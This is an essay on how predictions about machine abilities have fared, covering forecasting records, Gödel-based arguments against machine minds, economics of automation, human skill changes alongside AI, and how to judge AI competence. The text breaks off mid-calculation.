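He was not cautious enough about robots. In 2018 he thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house by 2025, and one that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, by 2026. By his account, neither had appeared by mid-2026. Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes, published that September, comes closer to the second prediction, but it measured three chores rather than movement around the whole home.

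Brooks has also declared several predictions correct before their dates. One is that no robot will help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He sees no serious progress towards such a robot. The forecast is reasonable, but counting it as correct early makes the scorecard look more settled than it is.

### Mathematics in 2026

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly machines would advance in mathematics. OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regarded as a step towards the full one. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full hypothesis came 45 days later. On the same day, according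 to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Such forecasts usually give the year by which the event is as likely as not, so a forecast of 2035 would not have ruled out a proof in 2026. But these forecasters had known about the quasi-Riemann result for more than five weeks.

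In March 2026, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prized such problems because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two areas that nobody had linked. In October he said that nobody should expect a proof of this one before 2050, but one came about a month later. Alpöge's account of the proof fits the second possibility Tao described in March. He says that he pointed Claude towards combining two quite different ideas, which had already worked together in a much simpler setting, and that Claude then went far beyond him. Tao may therefore have been right about what the proof required but wrong about when it would come.

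Forecasts about an open problem also combine two guesses, one about what machines can do and one about how hard the problem is. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians. By his own account it is far from ready. If it is correct, the hypothesis was closer to being resolved than most people thought, with or without machines, and some of the forecasters' error came from misjudging the mathematics.

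### An exam built to resist machines

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a test of 2,500 questions meant to stay hard for some time, because models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests. Experts around the world contributed the questions, which cover dozens of subjects. The test was intended to be the last academic test of its kind with fixed answers.

The leading models scored under 10% when the exam came out in early 2025, partly because its makers had removed questions that models of the time could answer. The makers wrote that models could plausibly score above 50% by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the best reported score was 48.4%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper from the same month, gives the top score on the exam's public leaderboard as about 38%.

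The models fell slightly short of 50% by the makers' date. The makers had only called that score plausible, so a near miss is compatible with their forecast. The forecast was still more accurate than most in this history, perhaps because it was for only a year ahead and concerned a number anyone could check.

### Surveys and tournaments

Famous predictions are a poor sample, since people remember the ones that went badly wrong. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to get a better sample by collecting 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' timelines were much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed.

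Predictions about specific tasks are easier to check than predictions about human-level AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the combined answers gave even odds that AI would write high-school essays as well as people by 2026, drive trucks by 2027 and work as surgeons by 2053. ChatGPT met the essay prediction about four years early. The dates for trucks and surgery have not arrived.

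Participants in forecasting tournaments have consistently underestimated machine progress in mathematics. In 2021, forecasters in a competition organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on AI gave an 8.6% chance that a machine would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave 2.3%. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached that level in 2025.

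A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better:

experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

experienced forecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. One question can't show that the forecasters were bad at forecasting, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the MATH result, the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis were three surprises in the same direction.

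### The predictions side by side

The table shows 13 of these predictions. "Will" means the forecaster expected machines to do the task by a given date, and "not before" means the forecaster expected them not to do it by then.

| Prediction | Kind | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion by 1967 | will | wrong; Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 40 years |
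| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer proves an important new theorem by 1967 | will | wrong; done by 2026 at the latest | up to 69 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer writes music of considerable aesthetic value by 1967 | will | no agreed test | unclear |
| Gelernter, 1960: machines prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 | will | wrong; done by 2026 at the latest | up to 66 years |
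| Dreyfus, 1965: no chess program can play even amateur chess | cannot, existing programs | overtaken by Greenblatt's program in 1967 | 2 years |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can play chess and Go only to a small extent | cannot, this kind of machine | wrong; champions lost in 1997 and 2016 | 32 and 51 years |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers cannot handle everyday language | cannot, this kind of machine | wrong; language models do | under 60 years |
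| Executives, by 2017: 18 forecasts about self-driving cars, due by 2025 | will | none had come true by January 2026 | over 8 years so far |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis without drivers, going anywhere in part of a major US city, no earlier than 2032 | not before | arguably wrong; he disputes it | about 6 years |
| Brooks, 2018: such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | not before | undecided; 15 cities in November 2026 | |
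| Brooks, 2018: a laboratory robot that gets around almost any US home no earlier than 2026 | not before | correct | over 8 years |
| Brooks, 2018: a laboratory robot that delivers a parcel into a house no earlier than 2025 | not before | correct | over 8 years |
| Tao, October 2026: no proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050 | not before | wrong | about a month |

Every clearly testable prediction that machines would be able to do something by a given date missed that date. The record of sceptics who gave dates is mixed and varies by subject. Brooks was right about robots and arguably wrong about cars, and Tao was wrong about a proof. Dreyfus was also wrong about what digital computers could never do, but planning a career around his claims would have done little harm.

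### Whether all such claims will fall

This history does not show that everyone who said machines could not do something was wrong, though people often conclude that it does and expect people who say it now to be wrong too. A machine can refute a claim that machines will never do something, but if the claim has no deadline, only a proof can confirm it. The record of settled claims would therefore look the same even if many of these claims were true.

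Suppose that people make 100 such claims, of which 50 are true. After some decades, machines have refuted 30 of the 50 false ones. The other 70 are still open. Somebody who looks up the settled cases finds:

30 wrong out of 30 settled = 100%

Yet half of all the claims are true and will never fall. The perfect record comes from the form of the claims.

Even a fair record would support less than the slogan says. An old rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that a run will continue, if one starts by treating every underlying rate as equally likely. After *n* claims have fallen out of *n*, the chance that the next *m* all fall is:

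(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With ten fallen claims, the chance that the next one falls is 11/12, or about 92%. The chance that the next ten all fall is 11/21, or about 52%, and for the next hundred it is about 10%. A record that makes the next claim likely to fall therefore doesn't make it likely that they all will. Someone who believes that machines can in principle do whatever a brain does may reasonably reject the starting assumption, but then that belief supports the conclusion, and the list of fallen claims adds little.

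The claims about what machines cannot do that have been disproved are a biased sample, because machines master easier tasks first. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made this point about machine translation in a passage that Dreyfus quoted. Researchers had solved a great many problems in the first years and thought that a working system was close, but they had solved the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. The claims that still stand have survived every attempt to disprove them so far.

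Solving the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence of machine ability than most of the hundreds of other open mathematical problems that people have solved with AI since September 2026. Nobody knows how many problems the same models tried and failed to solve. Yudkowsky points out that one could reasonably suspect that the famous problems solved by AI were just the ones that happened to suit it, but that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. It therefore can't have been chosen as an example because AI had solved it.

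Both sides also distort the record by rewording their claims. Dreyfus narrowed his theory about digital computers to a factual claim about them in 1965. Brooks still maintains that a taxi with nobody at the wheel is not driverless if someone can advise it remotely. Optimists can do the same, since Simon said in 1957 that machines already thought, learned and created, and left his listeners to decide what those words required.

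The record gives good reason to doubt any claim that a machine will never do a task because no one can imagine the method, however hard the task seems. Dreyfus, and Levy and Murnane, argued from "nobody can write the rules for this" to "machines will not do it", and although the first statement was true each time, the second did not follow from it.

It gives no date, though. A computer beat the world chess champion 40 years after Simon's prediction, and a person who had bet every year that the champion would lose within five years would have lost most of the bets. The accuracy of a predicted date depends more on the subject than on whether the forecaster is a sceptic. Since about 2021, machines have improved faster than forecast at mathematics and slower than forecast at housework. Brooks's prediction about robot hands is a sceptical claim about physical work with a date attached, which is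 the kind that has held up best. But progress in computer vision seemed just as slow until 2012, and his forecast runs to 2036, which leaves plenty of time for progress in robot hands to speed up in the same way.

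## Whether human and machine abilities stay matched

Forecasts about chess, driving and robot hands compare machines with a fixed level of human ability. Some people make a broader claim, that human and machine abilities will stay level, with every advance on one side matched by the other. This could mean that machines will come to equal people at everything, that people will keep some tasks while machines take others, or that people will improve or decline as machines advance. Any one of these could happen without the others. For example, everyone might still have a job even if machines were better at every job, and surgeons might lose skill long before a machine can perform surgery.

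### Equality at everything

Machines are unlikely to match people exactly at everything. They are already far ahead at arithmetic and chess, and will be further ahead by the time they can make a bed reliably. The claim worth testing is that machines will be at least as good as people at everything people can do.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, consider this a poor target for AI research. They argue that people seem to have general abilities only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever, but he is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and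 data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They may well be right that people have only a limited set of abilities, but that makes it easier for machines to match people. A machine would need only those abilities and wouldn't have to do everything computable, which is impossible.

Some philosophers have claimed to prove that no machine could match even those. Their argument starts from a theorem about arithmetic, and the dispute over that argument is the clearest case of a claim about machines leading to an answer and then to a new claim.

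### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough that a program could check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

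Gödel gave every statement and proof a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about whole numbers. He could then write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "The system S cannot prove this sentence."

If S proved G, a proof of G would exist, and S could confirm this by arithmetic. S would then contradict itself by also proving that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

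A second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning in the last paragraph can be carried out within S, so S can prove "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that these results show that minds are not machines. His argument has four premises:

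1. Every machine follows a finite number of definite rules, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. A machine that fully modelled a mind would be able to state truths of arithmetic, and the truths it could state would be those its system could prove.
3. If the machine is consistent, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.

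Lucas concluded that a mind can always do something that a given machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

This is an unusual limit claim because it names a different task for each machine. Lucas accepted that people might one day build a machine for any particular piece of mental behaviour. He denied only that one machine could do all of them, and compared this to the fact that every number has a larger one although no number is larger than all the rest. For any machine people named, Lucas promised a task that it could not do. This is consistent with von Neumann's earlier promise of a machine for any task people named, since a different machine may perform the missing task.

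Turing had considered this kind of argument eleven years earlier. He thought that people who catch out a machine in this way feel a genuine superiority, but that they give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased about it. He added that each "petty triumph" is over only one machine. Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better. He argued that even a trivial difference would show they are not the same, and that anyone who believes the mind is a machine has to believe it is some particular machine. This would be a good reply if the fourth premise were true.

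### Adding the missing sentence

The obvious repair is to give the machine the sentence it lacks as a new axiom. If S₀ is the original system and G₀ its Gödel sentence, this produces a series of stronger systems:

S₁ = S₀ + G₀

S₂ = S₁ + G₁

S₃ = S₂ + G₂, and so on

Lucas foresaw this reply and pointed out that each new machine has a new Gödel sentence. *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a similar series of systems, each adding the statement that the previous one is consistent. An engineer could install a rule that adds the whole infinite series at once. But that rule is definite, so the improved machine still has a Gödel sentence that is not in the series.

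Lucas took this to mean that the mind can always outdo any machine. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, the logician Stanisław Krajewski (2020) replies that a machine can do this too, because finding the Gödel sentence takes no insight. A program can read the description of any machine and print that machine's Gödel sentence. If Lucas were a machine and someone had his description, the program could print his Gödel sentence too.

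Continuing beyond the infinite series requires a way of naming larger and larger infinite stages, and no single program can name all the stages needed. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought any human would also reach a limit. Krajewski quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro as concluding that this longer contest supports neither side.

Turing hoped to escape the limit through learning. According to *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, he thought a computer could discover new rules, as mathematicians presumably do. Lucas would reply that a machine with a definite method of learning is still a definite machine. That is true of a machine that learns only from itself, but one that also learns from people and its surroundings does not correspond to a formal system that anyone could write down in advance.

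### Whether we know that we are consistent

The fourth premise is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional itself. A person has to know that S is consistent to assert G outright. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before the argument was in print.

People can reason about a formal system from outside it and still not know whether it is consistent. Krajewski's example is New Foundations, a version of set theory proposed by the philosopher W. V. Quine in 1937. When Krajewski wrote, experts still did not agree that anyone had proved it consistent. Sky Wilshaw settled the question only in 2024, when she finished using the proof assistant Lean to check a long proof by Randall Holmes. Mathematicians understood Gödel's theorem throughout those 87 years, but it did not help them see whether the Gödel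 sentence of New Foundations was true. A formal system that captured a human mind would be far more complicated than New Foundations.

Lucas replied that people are consistent apart from their mistakes. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. But people can fail to notice a contradiction. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Lucas granted that something similar could happen to arithmetic itself, and said that people would then repair it. But their willingness to repair contradictions doesn't show that their reasoning is consistent.

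In later papers Lucas argued that an opponent who proposes a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency. Krajewski answers that no program can list all the consistent machines without including any inconsistent ones. So if Lucas requires his opponent to recognise every consistent machine, he is assuming that people have an ability that machines lack, which is what he was trying to prove.

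Krajewski then turns the argument against Lucas with a short proof. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical method that produces, for every consistent machine, a sentence the machine cannot prove.

1. Since the method is mechanical, some machine, M, can print all the answers it ever gives.
2. Suppose that these answers never contradict each other. Then M is consistent.
3. The method must therefore answer M with a sentence that M does not print.
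4. But M prints every answer the method gives, so this is impossible.

The answers must therefore contradict each other. Lucas could avoid this by answering only machines he was sure were consistent, but he would leave some consistent machines unanswered. He could also insist that his method is not mechanical, but that again assumes his conclusion.

### Whiteley's sentence

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, who likened Lucas's argument to a conjuring trick in *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962), wrote a sentence that Lucas himself can't assert without contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives it as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas is consistent, he can't assert the sentence, so it is true, and both other people and machines can say so.

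This example exposes a gap in Lucas's reasoning, even if, as a defender can object, it is a trick of English, closer to the liar paradox than to arithmetic. Whiteley could consistently assert a sentence that Lucas could not, and nobody would conclude that the two men had different kinds of mind.

Moravec (1995) used the same device in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, a dialogue he wrote as a book review. In it, a robot offers the physicist Roger Penrose the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot explains that Penrose can see that the sentence is true only by splitting himself in two, so that one part observes what "Penrose" may believe. A robot can do much the same by running a second proof-checking system alongside the first.

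### Penrose's version

Penrose had revived Lucas's argument in two books. In the second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he tried to avoid having to inspect a complicated system and see that it is consistent. His new argument relies on soundness, which means proving only true statements, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematical reasoning I am capable of.
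2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F", I get a larger system, F′, which is also sound.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, and F′ contains both.
5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning after all.

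In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) considered this version of Penrose's argument much better than earlier ones, and at first saw no decisive flaw. He came to think the problem is in the second step, where Penrose assumes that he *knows* his reasoning is sound. Building on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, Chalmers showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without any premise about machines.

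A thinker who is certain of having no contradictory beliefs will contradict themselves when they reason about the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If they believed it, they would notice this, and would then believe both that they believed it and that they did not. They are certain that this can't happen, so they conclude that they do not believe the sentence. But the sentence states exactly that, so now they do believe it, which is the contradiction they had ruled out.

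Penrose blamed the contradiction in his argument on the assumption that he was a formal system. If Chalmers is right, Penrose's certainty that his own reasoning was sound is enough to produce a contradiction, so the argument gives no reason to reject the assumption that he was a formal system.

Penrose (1996) replied that his argument concerns only statements that a particular computation will never stop. Chalmers's sentence is not one of these. Penrose imagined a being that asserts all the true statements about which computations never stop, and no false ones, and pointed out that this being can trust itself without contradiction.

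This is a fair reply to the claim that self-trust *must* be contradictory. But Penrose's imaginary being is infallible by definition, whereas mathematicians can be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 that nobody showed to be wrong until 1890. Penrose distinguished correctable slips like this from what mathematicians regard as unassailable. His argument works, however, only if mathematicians know that everything they now regard as unassailable is true.

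### Who is left ahead

Krajewski reports that most logicians reject the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, who have not proved that machines must fall short of people, but no opponent of theirs has shown that the mind is a machine. Gödel's theorem is compatible with the mind being something other than a machine, an inconsistent machine, or a consistent machine that cannot prove that it is one. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine, but he thought his theorem established only that either this is true or there are problems in arithmetic that people can never solve.

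Even if Lucas's argument had succeeded, it would have had little practical importance. He called the question that defeats the machine "niggling", and his argument contains no example of useful mathematics, let alone a job, that people can do and machines cannot. Whether machines will equal people at everything is therefore a matter for observation, and household robots show that they have not done so yet.

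### Keeping a share of the work

People could keep working even if machines became better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 using trade between countries. Under this principle, who should do which work depends on how much of one thing each worker gives up by doing another.

Suppose that a machine and a person can each write reports or clean rooms:

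| | Reports per hour | Rooms per hour | Reports given up for each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both. Now suppose that it runs for eight hours a day and that someone has to clean 16 rooms. If the machine works alone, the rooms take it 16 / 3 ≈ 5.3 hours, and in the remaining time it writes:

(8 − 16/3) × 30 = 80 reports

If the person spends eight hours cleaning the 16 rooms, the machine can write reports all day:

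8 × 30 = 240 reports

Hiring the person adds 160 reports a day, even though the machine cleans faster. The person keeps the task where they are closest to the machine's performance, which may not be the task they would choose.

The person can earn a living this way only while machine time is scarce. The owner will not pay the person more than it would cost to have a machine clean the same rooms, which takes 5.3 machine-hours. If a machine-hour costs $30, the person can earn up to $160 a day. If it costs $1, the limit is about $5. The person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning but can no longer live on the wage. Something similar happened to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 because a tractor could do the work for less than it cost to feed the animals.

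### A growth model with costly physical work

If Moravec's paradox continues to hold, the work that people keep will be mostly physical. In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, machines can do any task given enough computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes the model's assumption that mental and physical tasks are equally costly to automate.

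In Bara's numerical example, the economy needs mental and physical work in a combination that always gives each half of all income. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations if the work is mental and 10²¹ if it is physical. There are a billion hours of human work a year, and computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. Machines can take over each kind of work once there is enough computing power to replace all the hours:

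mental: 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ operations, after about 11.5 years

physical: 10²¹ × 10⁹ = 10³⁰ operations, after about 92 years

Workers receive all the income at first, half of it once machines do the mental work, and none by year 100. Because of the paradox, they keep earning half of all income for about 80 years.

These dates depend on a questionable starting figure. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² FLOPS, a unit that normally means operations per second, but the example treats this figure as the total for a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the annual total would be about 3 × 10²⁹. Machines could then do all the mental work immediately and all the physical work after about six years. On the other hand, a billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 people. With a workforce of 3.5 billion, the physical work would last about 50 years. The example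 is useful for showing how the model behaves, but not for predicting dates.

Workers keep their share permanently only if computing power stops growing or if some essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. Bara assumes that such a task exists, to represent physical limits such as energy. This is hard to believe of any task people already do, because the human body does it with a finite brain and the energy from a few meals a day.

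The model also includes only the computing power needed for physical work, although poor hands and a lack of touch limit robots too. A cheap, durable robot hand with a good sense of touch could therefore end the workers' advantage long before computing power reached the level in the model. Even then, the jobs most likely to survive are those in which customers want a person, as audiences do at a chess tournament.

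### People who learn from machines

Human ability also changes, and Go provides the best record of how. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare how each move affected the chance of winning with how the program's choice would have affected it. Human moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these new moves tended to be better than before.

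Because a program judged the moves, players could raise their scores by copying moves that programs rate highly. The scores are still a reasonable measure of skill, since the programs beat every human player. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from deeper understanding and how much from memorising openings.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether people could learn chess ideas from a machine. They studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and looked for patterns in its internal calculations that guided its moves. They kept only the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that did not appear in human games. Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the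 same kind. All four did better on the second set. With only four players and no comparison group, the study can't rule out that practice alone explains the improvement, but it suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has learned.

Neither study shows people catching up. The players improved, but the programs remained far stronger.

### Amateurs who beat a superhuman program

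People have nevertheless beaten top Go programs by exploiting a weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Its main tactic was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not defend in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Researchers later trained KataGo to resist such attacks, but newly trained attackers still found ways to beat it.

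A machine found the weakness, and human Go ability had not caught up. The attacking program could beat KataGo, which could beat any professional who did not know the trick, but the attacker was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it easily. Asking whether people and machines are "level" at Go makes little sense, because the answer depends on who plays whom and what they know about each other. A person who knows where a machine fails can sometimes beat it without becoming better at the task overall.

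### Doctors who lose practice

Machines can also make people worse. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors had found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before, and found one in 145 of 648 afterwards:

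226 / 795 ≈ 28.4% and 145 / 648 ≈ 22.4%

That is a relative fall of about a fifth, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have come to depend on the system and looked less carefully without it. Changes in the patients or the workload may also have contributed. The study did not assign patients at random, and the clinics became busier, performing 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those done with AI. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original rate. If lost skill were the whole explanation, one would expect the system to make up for it.

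A 2024 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gives stronger evidence, though about students. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with pupils who practised without it, those with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in an exam taken without GPT-4. Pupils whose version gave hints instead of answers did much better in practice and about the same in the exam.

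This may also explain why the Go players improved. They studied the programs between games and then had to play without them, whereas the doctors had the system available while they worked. People seem to become more able when they use machines to learn, and less able when they rely on machines instead of thinking for themselves. Neither effect tends to keep people level with machines.

### The AI effect

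Human and machine abilities can also appear to stay matched because people tend to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. This tendency is called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an odd paradox, in which each success leaves AI researchers with only the problems they have not yet solved. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, which means that machines can never become intelligent under his definition.

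The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) looked for a related change in how people see themselves. In a series of experiments with about 800 participants, mostly American adults, some read an article about advances in AI and others read about something unrelated, such as the remarkable abilities of trees. All then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. People thought machines could share some of these attributes, such as logic and the use of language, but saw others, such as morality, personality and relationships, as distinctively human. Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the other participants did.

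This shows that news about machines can change what people say matters about being human. It is weaker evidence for the AI effect, because participants rated what is essential to humanity, not what counts as intelligence. They also hadn't committed to an earlier view that they could then abandon. Someone who reads about a calculating machine and then says that love matters more than calculation may only have been reminded of a belief they already held.

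### Moving the goalposts or finding a poor test

The AI effect can occur because people discover that a test did not measure what they thought it did, though sometimes it is a way of cheating, as AI researchers often treat it. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be too bored to play. Deep Blue then beat the world champion and could do nothing else. Anyone who concluded that chess does not require general intelligence had learned this from the machine's inability to do other tasks, not from the mere fact that it was a machine. Researchers learned the same thing about Winograd schemas when models that solved them failed other simple questions.

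Three questions help to tell the difference. The first is whether the critic can name something else the machine should be able to do if it had the ability, and whether the machine fails at that. The second is whether the critic would apply the new standard to people. A critic who dismisses a machine's proof because a person suggested the approach should also give less credit to a doctoral student whose supervisor did the same. The third is whether the critic admits changing the test. Someone who said in 1990 that chess required real intelligence, and in 1998 that it never had, should explain the earlier mistake.

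A person who was wrong about what chess requires may change their test for intelligence in good faith, but they should be less confident when they name the next task that only a real intelligence could do. Their mistake shows that people can be badly wrong about which abilities depend on which others.

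## How to use such claims when judging an AI system

A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system has to judge that particular system, so it learns little from the fact that Hofstadter was wrong about chess. It usually has to rely on a list of tests that the system passed or failed, and either result can be misleading.

### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system did on a given test, and competence is what it can do under suitable conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without being competent, while one who panics performs badly despite knowing the subject. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction. A machine that fails at something people can do may lack the ability, or something incidental may have stopped it from showing the ability. Firestone called for "species-fair"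 comparisons, in which people and machines work under similar constraints.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that two opposite errors are common when judging language models. One is to assume that a failure always shows inability. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

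An AI system can also fail a test that it would pass with more computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can make as many internal passes over a problem as the user allows. One test question, much like a Winograd schema, described someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars who needed larger jars because something was too big, and asked what was too big. After a few passes the model chose the jars, and after more passes it correctly chose the glow sticks.

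The opposite error is to dismiss a success because the machine did not reach it in a human way. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would not be competent, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table, but a model that had learned a general method would be competent even if no person adds that way. A critic can fairly ask whether the method works on new cases, but whether it resembles human thinking is a separate question.

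Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a failure is incidental. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell, which they took as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run a program. This may be right, but anyone can defend a supposed ability by blaming the test conditions, so that explanation needs its own test. Researchers could let the models run a counting program and see whether the scores recover.

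Whether performance or competence matters more depends on the decision. A hospital should care mostly about how a system performs under the hospital's own conditions, since an ability that doesn't show up there won't help its patients. Someone assessing whether a system could help a criminal should care more about competence, because the criminal may find conditions under which the system performs better than it did in testing.

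### Why one success can outweigh several failures

Suppose that someone gives even odds that a system has a certain ability. If it has the ability, it will show it on 60% of tries. If it does not, it will still succeed by a fluke on 2% of tries. After one success, the probability that it has the ability is:

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.30 / 0.31 ≈ 97%

After one failure, it is:

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.20 / 0.69 ≈ 29%

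A success almost settles whether the system has the ability, because it is 30 times as likely with the ability as without it. A failure is weaker evidence. Even a capable system fails on 40% of tries, so a failure is only about two and a half times as likely without the ability as with it.

This asymmetry depends on flukes being rare. If the test's answers had leaked into the training data, a system without the ability might succeed half the time, and one success would raise the probability only to 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that has the ability in this example still fails two times in five.

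Repeated failures can be strong evidence if they are independent. After five independent failures, the probability that the system has the ability falls to about 1%:

0.40⁵ / (0.40⁵ + 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.010 / 0.914 ≈ 1%

Now suppose that the 60% figure hides two situations. There is a 30% chance that something in the setup, such as a limit on the length of answers, makes success impossible every time. Otherwise, a capable system succeeds on six tries in seven. The chance of success on the first try is still 0.7 × 6/7 = 60%, but the chance that a capable system fails five times in a row is now:

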